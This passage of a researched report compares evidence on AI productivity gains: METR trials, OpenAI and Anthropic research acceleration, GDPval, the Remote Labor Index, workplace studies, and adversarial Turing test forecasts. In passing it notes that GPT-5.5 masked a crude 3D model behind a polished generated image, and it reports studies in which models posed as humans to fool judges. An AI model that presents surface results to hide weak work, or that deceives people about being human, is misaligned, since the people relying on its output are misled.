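METR has since tried a design that avoids the refusals. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had AI and were asked to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, with eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

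This pilot used a single task and compared a new AI with an older one. It did not directly measure the gain over working without AI, which must be larger if Opus 4.6 already helped. But participants could not keep the best tasks out of the experiment, and none had to give up their tools.

### Agents in OpenAI's own research

AI companies use coding agents more heavily than almost anyone else, so their staff are a useful early case. In November 2026, OpenAI published a second report on its own research, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Without human help, its agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

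Better agents explain some of the rise. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over those months, and better choices may explain the rest.

Averages hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A likely reason is that monitoring mostly means spotting known kinds of problems, while inference code must be both fast and correct and must work with many other parts of a large system.

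These rates imply very different speed-ups. Suppose a three-hour task needs five minutes of instruction and 15 of review, and a person redoes every failure from scratch. The delegation formula gives a speed-up of 3.1 at a success rate of 79%, 1.5 at 46% and less than 1.2 at 25%. All three figures would be higher if failures could be repaired quickly, but a researcher whose week contains all these kinds of work would still be far from ten times faster.

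Measures of activity have grown much more. In October, agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, eleven times as much as at the start of the period, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at their daily peak. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day and the heaviest users about $23,000, which few ordinary offices could afford. In its September report, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures.

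A survey question in the November report gives a better estimate of the agents' value. The median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If output is proportional to headcount, a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, so each person achieves about 1.7 times as much. Someone who expected a tenfold gain should be willing to give up 90% of the team. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues for other reasons.

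The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the report examined, but that Codex helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

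The main evidence is a single score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

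METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to the pace rising further over the next year.

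Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company had been more conservative in public, saying in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

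These numbers all measure how fast a benchmark score rises, not how much faster a worker gets. The score depends on computing power and the number of staff as well as on how much each person gets done. A company that hired twice as many researchers could improve its models faster even if no researcher worked faster.

Researchers can also speed up more than the models do. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, it alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Under Kwa's rule of thumb, the pace of research grows with researchers' output to the power of 0.55, so this corresponds to researchers who are about 2.7 times as productive. Researchers who were ten times as productive would raise the pace to about 3.5 times the old rate, above the top of METR's interval. The comparison is rough, because the exponent is uncertain and a benchmark score has no natural unit, but it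 suggests that a tenfold gain per researcher would have been hard to miss.

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If that 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, the work would go only 1.35 times faster, by Amdahl's law. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with the other 74%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly publish the share of their work that AI leads.

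### How the tenfold claims hold up

Several published figures are near or above ten, but they measure very different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Compared with | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Issues that a developer kept out of METR's trial | The same issues without AI | The developer |
| Up to 13 times | Work that METR's staff gave to coding agents | Estimated time without AI | A language model |
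| 10 times or more | Value of work, for seven people in METR's survey | Their work without AI | The respondents |
| 8 times | Code merged per contributor at Anthropic, which Kwa analysed | 2021 to 2024 | Anthropic, by counting |
| 11 times | Running time of agents per researcher at OpenAI | Earlier in 2026 | OpenAI, from its records |

The last two are fairly reliable counts, but they don't measure time saved. The other three, which do concern time or value, depend on estimates of what would have happened without AI.

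Measurements are most likely to leave out the time other people spend on review. A developer's two hours end when they submit the change, but a colleague may then spend another hour reviewing it. If reviewing handwritten code would have taken only 20 minutes, the work takes three hours in total instead of about 20 hours, and the speed-up is about seven times rather than ten.

Surveys at AI companies have produced lower figures, but these are also hard to interpret. In an Anthropic report discussed in a LessWrong thread by wunan, the median heavy user claimed to be twice as productive and the mean was more than three times, so a few people must have claimed far more than the rest. Some participants in the thread suspected that the numbers were inflated, and one cited METR's first trial, in which developers felt faster but worked more slowly. METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic staff survey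 for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Anthropic later reported a fourfold productivity gain with its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a gain this large, if true, would radically shorten the author's AI timelines. The post asks Anthropic to publish the exact question it asked and how long people spent answering it. It also asks for the company's own estimate in a more precise unit, such as how many times faster its staff would have to work without AI to make the same progress.

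No controlled trial of programmers has found an average gain close to tenfold, but most of the trials are small or old, and METR's follow-up missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. A tenfold gain is believable for tasks that are tedious by hand, easy to describe and quick to check, like the invoice script. Programmers can now choose more of those tasks, but they still spend part of their week deciding what to build and reviewing what others have built.

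Comparing programmers' speed with and without AI is getting harder, because fewer programmers will agree to work without it. Future trials will probably compare one model with another, as METR's pilot did. Multiplying the results of several such trials could eventually give a speedup of more than tenfold, but it would apply only to the kind of task in the trials, which by then may be one that nobody would have attempted without AI.

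## Measured effects on other office work

Most office work outside programming can't be checked with automatic tests, so researchers have to ask professionals to judge an AI system's work, such as a legal memo or a brochure. Two large tests of this kind found very different results for the same models. Studies of real workplaces mostly find gains well under twofold.

### How GDPval works

GDPval is OpenAI's test of whether models can produce the reports, spreadsheets, slides and other files that professionals deliver. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US output. Within these they chose 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital tasks, and collected at least 30 tasks for each, 1,320 in all. Each task goes through five steps:

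1. A professional, with 14 years' experience on average, turns a piece of their own work into a written request, adds any files it needs, and supplies the finished work.
2. Other experts review the task, about five times on average, and correct anything unrealistic or missing.
3. The model receives the request and the files, and produces its own version without asking questions.
4. An expert in the same occupation compares the two versions without knowing which is which. One comparison takes more than an hour.
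5. The model's score is the share of comparisons that it wins or ties.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises several of the public tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quotation for a possible client. The manager gets a spreadsheet of prices but has to look up the World Health Organization standards that the quotation must meet.

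The comparison is not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and xAI's Grok occasionally included its own name in its work. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so the ratings depend a lot on taste.

Scores have risen quickly. At launch in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% that December, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*. In 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. Ties make up a fair part of such figures. GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2, scored 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

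OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs newer models on the same tasks but compares them only with one another. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 led in November 2026 with a rating of 1,866, compared with 1,730 for Claude Opus 5, released in July. On the usual scale for such ratings, the newer model should win about 69% of comparisons with the older one. The models' work is evidently still improving, but the ranking includes no human work, so it can't show how often either model would beat a professional.

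### Ninety times faster, until somebody checks

Experts took 404 minutes on average to complete each of the 220 public tasks. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster, but an expert then needed 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues put these times into their version of the delegation formula, which includes the model's running time and counts an attempt as a success only if an expert prefers it to the human version.

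| Model | Share of comparisons won | Speed-up, model's time only | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models, but using it would have slowed the experts down because they would have spent nearly two hours checking work that was better than their own one time in eight. For GPT-5, the total is 360 minutes, made up of 4.5 minutes of running time, 109 minutes of review, and 61% of 404 minutes for the redone tasks.

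The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for newer models. If a model ran as fast as GPT-5, and experts accepted its work in the 84.9% of cases where GPT-5.5 won or tied, the average time would fall to about 175 minutes, a speed-up of 2.3 times. If the model never failed, the speed-up would be 3.6 times. For a tenfold speed-up, the expert would also have to review the work in about a third of the time review takes now.

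These figures understate AI's speed-up in some ways. Much of the losing work was still usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, they rated only about 29% as bad or worse. If professionals redid only those, GPT-5's speed-up would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12. Managers also review people's work, and adding 109 minutes of review to the human time raises a perfect model's maximum speed-up from 3.6 to 4.5. A manager who set the task can probably check the result faster than a grader who has never seen the task.

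However, the experts called about 3% of the losing entries catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. The calculation treats these like any other losing entry.

The models themselves have become slower as they do more work on each task. OpenAI put GPT-5.2 at more than 11 times the speed of experts, compared with 90 times for GPT-5. The slowdown hardly matters if the professional does something else while the model runs.

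### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on whole freelance projects. Researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the AI training-data company Scale AI bought past work from freelancers, mostly on the online marketplace Upwork, and kept 240 projects. Each project includes the client's brief, any accompanying files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

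One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and photorealistic pictures of it in two kinds of gold. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects for which a majority of evaluators decide that the client would accept it.

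When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The *RLI* sorts the failures into overlapping groups. About 46% of failures involved amateurish work and 36% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too early. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, reports and finding data.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the rise since launch comes from better test conditions. Agents originally had an hour and $30 per project. They now have up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. They also have more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises each draft. But Opus 4.8 had the same set-up apart from the budget and scored about half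 as much as Fable 5, so a better model probably accounts for a large part of the gain.

An agent that completes 15.8% of projects acceptably saves little time if a person has to redo the others from scratch. Suppose a client gives every project to Fable 5, spends an hour checking each result and hires a freelancer to redo the failures. The average project then takes about 25 hours of human time instead of 29, a speed-up of 1.14 times. Repairing a nearly finished project would save more time than redoing it. The Center for AI Safety noted, for example, that Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts but had crudely shaped prongs, which a jewellery designer might be able to fix.

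The organisation also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom in 3D and supply pictures of it. It supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the 3D model itself was crude and untextured. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. For work like this, an employer can't yet rely on a second AI system to check the results.

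### Why the same model scores 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed 6.3% of the projects in the freelance test to a client's standard.

The kind of work explains much of the gap. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and end in text or office files. People had to be able to evaluate the freelance projects by looking or listening, so the projects lean heavily towards 3D models, video, music and design. Language models are much weaker at these. Some standard programs, including Photoshop, also don't run on the Linux computers the agents used, so the agents had to use less capable substitutes.

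Task length seems a less likely explanation, even though the freelance projects took people about four times as long on average. Models won less often on longer tasks within GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects did not fall as human working time rose. Agents could finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's time horizon, which works well for software, is therefore a poor measure for this mix of work.

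Most office jobs probably resemble GDPval's tasks more than animation, but GDPval leaves out much of what makes those jobs hard. Each task's request contains everything the worker needs to know, and the tasks exclude confidential data, company software and conversations with colleagues. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the figures, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

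APEX-Agents, a test by the recruitment company Mercor, includes some of the mess that GDPval leaves out by making the agent find the relevant documents among files from unrelated clients and projects. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and take experts about two hours. One task is to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal under European law. In February 2026, the best score was 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. The two percentages measure different things, since APEX-Agents has an AI model check the answers against a list of facts, but a lower score on APEX-Agents is what one would expect if finding the context is a large part of the work.

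Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, so the results come from people who know exactly what their employer would accept. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand over several tasks to AI and failed on all of them. That October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average on a larger set of tasks. Because this score includes partial credit and the set of tasks was different, the two results do not show how much models improved in between.

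Together, these tests cover a small part of office work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 tests to a government list of 18,797 job tasks and found that the tests covered 924, or about 5%. Only 21 of 51 office and administrative occupations had at least one task with five or more test questions. Mercor sells such tests, so it benefits from finding gaps, but the count is plausible.

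### Trials in real workplaces

The best-known field study, *Generative AI at Work* by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,172 customer support agents while their company gave them an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during chats with customers. With it, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained most, while the best ones became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. The technology dates from 2020 and 2021, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. Still, the study has an advantage over many later ones because the company counted resolved issues, so nobody had to estimate how long the work would have taken.

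Experiments with single tasks find larger gains. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave 453 professionals short writing tasks. Those with ChatGPT worked about 1.7 times as fast, taking 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had law students do six kinds of legal work. OpenAI's o1-preview model raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of them. The largest gain therefore multiplied productivity by about 2.4, on assignments that were complete but self-contained.

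Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used a different method and estimated a much larger gain, a roughly fivefold speed-up. Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that AI had cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic calculated that US labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points faster each year if the whole economy adopted AI of that quality over ten years.

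The main weakness is that the conversations do not record time spent outside the chat. A user may copy out a draft and spend an hour correcting it, or throw it away. In the GDPval calculation, leaving out this kind of time raised the estimated speedup from 1.12 times to 90 times. The choice of tasks also favours AI, as in METR's transcripts, and the estimates of the time without AI come from the product being evaluated.

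Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, lawyers, journalists and office clerks, for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the records showed no effect on pay or hours in any occupation, and the study ruled out an average effect of more than 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could take on long tasks.

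An effect that is small on average can be larger for particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The fall was larger where people use AI to do tasks outright than where they use it as a helper. Other economists have pointed to higher interest rates and a hiring slump in technology firms, which began at about the same time. The study compared workers within the same firm to allow for this, but it was not an experiment.

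Freelance markets should react sooner than payrolls, because a client can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang's study of 2.26 million Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while their hourly rate became more useful. One would expect this if clients thought AI had narrowed the difference between good and average freelancers.

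A 7% fall is small for a market made up entirely of separate, computer-based jobs. One possible reason is that AI also creates work. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork from November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work than others. Both companies benefit from that finding. Neither study directly measures how fast people work.

US companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That count could be too high, because a company that is short of money may prefer to blame AI for its cuts, or too low, because it excludes companies that quietly leave posts empty. For comparison, US employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, for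 all reasons.

### Many users, little profit

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily.

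Firms have moved more slowly. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

A company whose profit rises by 1% and one whose profit doubles both count towards the 37%, so the share can stay flat even if gains grow at the companies that already had them. Competition can also pass the gain to customers. If all translation agencies become twice as fast and halve their prices, they may earn no more than before.

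National productivity figures should include gains that don't appear in profits, but they are too noisy to show small ones. US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily became 10% more productive, and everyone else's productivity stayed the same, total output would rise by about 1.6%. Spread over three years, that rise would be too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations. If the same employees had become ten times as productive, total output would have more than doubled. It has not grown nearly that much, so a tenfold gain cannot yet be normal even among daily users.

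These statistics leave out some benefits. Stanford HAI estimates that US consumers get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. That is equal to roughly half a percent of US output, and much of it has nothing to do with work.

### Is the gain late, or is it small?

People disagree about why scores have risen much faster than output, and the answer affects what to expect from a near-AGI system.

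One view is that the gain will come once adoption catches up. Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval on this assumption. They note that electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread because rules, habits and procedures had to change first, and they treat usage and growth figures as lagging indicators of what AI can do. Computers are the usual precedent. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. On this view, present figures mostly reflect older models and firms that have not reorganised, and a strong model released today would raise output for years even if AI made no further progress.

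The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the other view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between new AI methods, the products built with them, and the slow process by which organisations learn to use those products. They argue that better models do not remove the limits on the speed of this last process. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rebuilt the floor plan and retrained the staff, which took decades. Where mistakes are serious, an organisation has to learn how a system fails before it can rely on it, and that takes experience in the real setting. Much of the knowledge a job needs is also unwritten, so no model could have learned it from text.

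They also doubt that AI is spreading unusually fast. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but its results implied that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Opening a chatbot is also free, whereas buying a computer in the 1980s was a serious commitment. The same objection applies to Stanford's 53% figure, and the small share of daily users that Gallup found supports it.

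Some of the evidence counts against each side. Factory owners had to tear out machinery to use electric motors, but a computer-use agent works with the software an office already has, so one large cause of delay may be weaker this time. Unwritten knowledge is also less of a barrier once an agent can read a company's messages and files. But slow adoption alone should not limit the gains of people who already use the tools. The estimated gains are still far below tenfold for experts reviewing GDPval work, who had the model's output in front of them, and for OpenAI's researchers, who use agents all day. Hong and colleagues also distrust the scores themselves, because developers sometimes train models for the tests and testers prefer tasks they can grade easily.

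In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgments by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI improves gradually across many kinds of work and seldom jumps suddenly in one. If gains in output are delayed only because adoption lags behind AI's abilities, output should climb steadily over several years. A long flat stretch followed by a leap would be harder to explain.

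Better data could separate the two views. The most useful experiment would randomly assign offices to use a new model or keep the old one, and follow both groups for a year or more. The company would need to record finished work, the hours spent by everyone involved (including reviewers), and the cost of errors that are found later. If output jumped soon after the new model arrived, the model's ability was the main obstacle. If output rose slowly in both groups as people rearranged their work, slow adoption was the main obstacle. If neither happened even though staff used the system for much of the day, the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe would be the most likely explanation.

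Ordinary statistics could also help if they measured how much firms use AI. A yes-or-no survey question about AI use does not distinguish a firm that drafts one email a week with AI from one whose agent handles every invoice. Reporting the share of working hours that involve AI, alongside output for the same firms, would show whether output is growing faster at the heaviest users than at the rest. Among capability measures, the Remote Labor Index is closest to what an employer needs to know, and a version for accounts, contracts and correspondence would be more informative than a further gain of a few points on GDPval.

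## The adversarial Turing test as a criterion

Forecasters predicting when AGI will arrive need an event that people can recognise when it happens. A slow rise in output is hard to recognise, so many forecasters have used a hard version of the Turing test instead. The test involves no office work, and its value as a criterion depends on whether a good judge can find any important gap in a machine's abilities just by talking to it.

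### From Turing's game to the harder versions

In Alan Turing's 1950 game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine, which does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as when the man played.

In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot et al., 2025) and *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa et al., 2026) both point out that this was a forecast, not a pass mark. The University of Reading treated it as a pass mark in 2014, when it announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the test. The chatbot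 posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its odd answers. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (Press and Appearances, 2014) reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

Later versions add up to three conditions that make such a pass harder:

- In an adversarial test, the judges do their best to unmask the machine, and the human participants, called confederates or foils, do their best to show that they are human.
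- A long test lasts at least two hours, so a judge can return to earlier answers, or teach the participants something new and see who has learned it.
- In an informed test, the judges and confederates are experts on current AI and know how it tends to fail.

The last condition departs from Turing, who said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines. He guessed then that it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed.

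### Six versions and their passing rules

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with $20,000 at stake. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. A full session repeats this at least three times. The computer has to convince two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

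Metaculus has two AGI questions that combine a Turing test with other tasks. The weaker one, which Anthony opened, uses the standard for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest held from 1991 to 2019. A program had to convince half the jury, and none ever won the medal. According to a copy of the rules from Our World in Data (2023), a credible statement by a system's developers can settle the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

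*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) set a stronger standard, with a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can also send images and audio. Barnett's later Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), covers only the conversation.

In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, forecast various risks over four months. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes the tournament's definition of advanced AI as stricter than the weak Metaculus question's and looser than the strong one's.

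In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety adapted Barnett's conversation-only question. In its version, the machine competes with a person who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and can consult experts.

| Version | Conversation | Passing rule | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Two hours per interview, text only | Two of three judges convinced, and a median rank at least equal to those of two of three people | None |
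| Metaculus, weak AGI | Loebner silver medal standard | Half the jury convinced | Language puzzles, a school examination, a video game |
| Metaculus, strong AGI | Two hours, adversarial, with images and audio | One well-designed demonstration | Expert questions, programming, assembling a model car |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | At least two hours, with expert judges and confederates | Half the judges rate the AI more human than a third of the confederates | None |
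| Persuasion Tournament | Two hours, adversarial | A "reliable" pass | Expert questions, programming, a video game |
| Samotsvety | Adversarial, no set length | Half the judges rate the AI more human than a third of the confederates | None |

Suppose six judges each rank the AI and six confederates from most to least human. Under Samotsvety's rule, the AI passes if at least half the judges (three) each place it above at least a third of the confederates (two). If the judges place it above four, three, two, one, zero and zero confederates, it passes because the first three judges each place it above at least two.

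Yet in that example the AI won only 10 of its 36 comparisons with a person, and six wins in the right comparisons would have been enough. In Turing's game, the machine has to do as well as the man, which in practice means winning about half the time. The Kurzweil–Kapor rule is also stricter, since the computer has to look at least as human as two thirds of the people. Samotsvety's version is difficult only because of who takes part and how hard they try.

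### The forecasts

The table gives medians unless it states a probability. Metaculus has a separate question on the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). Longterm Wiki keeps a dated copy of the strong AGI question.

| Version | Date of forecast | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | September 2025 | 85% chance of a pass before 2030 | Metaculus |
| Weak AGI | October 2022 | 2028 | Hadshar |
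| Weak AGI | October 2025 | October 2027 | Anthony |
| Strong AGI | October 2022 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| Strong AGI | February 2025 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| Strong AGI | October 2025 | October 2033 | Barnett |
| Strong AGI | March 2026 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | February 2025 | February 2029 | Metaculus |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | October 2025 | May 2029 | Metaculus |
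| Tournament, superforecasters | October 2022 | 2060 | Hadshar |
| Tournament, experts | October 2022 | 2046 | Hadshar |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | 2041 (average of eight medians) | Samotsvety |

The median forecast for strong AGI moved three and a half years later during 2025, while AI systems were improving quickly. Over the same months, the median for the long, informed test moved by only three months. Most of the delay therefore probably came from the strong question's other requirements, most likely the one that a robot assemble a model car.

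Samotsvety's forecasters gave individual median dates for AGI ranging from 2034 to 2060. On average, they gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. The group noted that its forecasting record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year.

The superforecasters' date of 2060 now looks too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Those forecasts were short-term, but their errors are a reason to trust superforecasters' long-term dates less.

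Forecasters also disagree about the bet. In November 2025, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* gave a 52% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. Metaculus forecasters gave 85% two months earlier. Part of the gap may come from doubts about whether anyone will hold the test in time. A full session takes at least 72 hours of interviews, and anyone who calls one before 2029 has to pay for it.

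Play-money prices can also move for reasons unrelated to AI. In December 2025, a Manifold market on a "high quality" adversarial test gave an expected year of 2032. By May 2026, Manifold's *AGI When?* showed 2046, although nothing had happened in between to suggest that AGI was 14 years further away.

None of the six versions has a recorded pass. The questions on weak AGI and the long, informed test were still open in October 2025, and the question on strong AGI was open in March 2026. No experiment published since then appears to have met the two-hour conditions. Metaculus resolved a related question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, as "ambiguous" in October 2021, two years after the last contest.

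### GPT-4.5 and the five-minute test

The best evidence on real conversations comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in 2025. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each round, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. Interrogators guessing at random would choose the AI system as the human half the time.

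Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the same persona. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models could appear human but seemed less able to work out how on their own.

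Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's words into questions, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. ELIZA won 23% of its games. Some interrogators judged it to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

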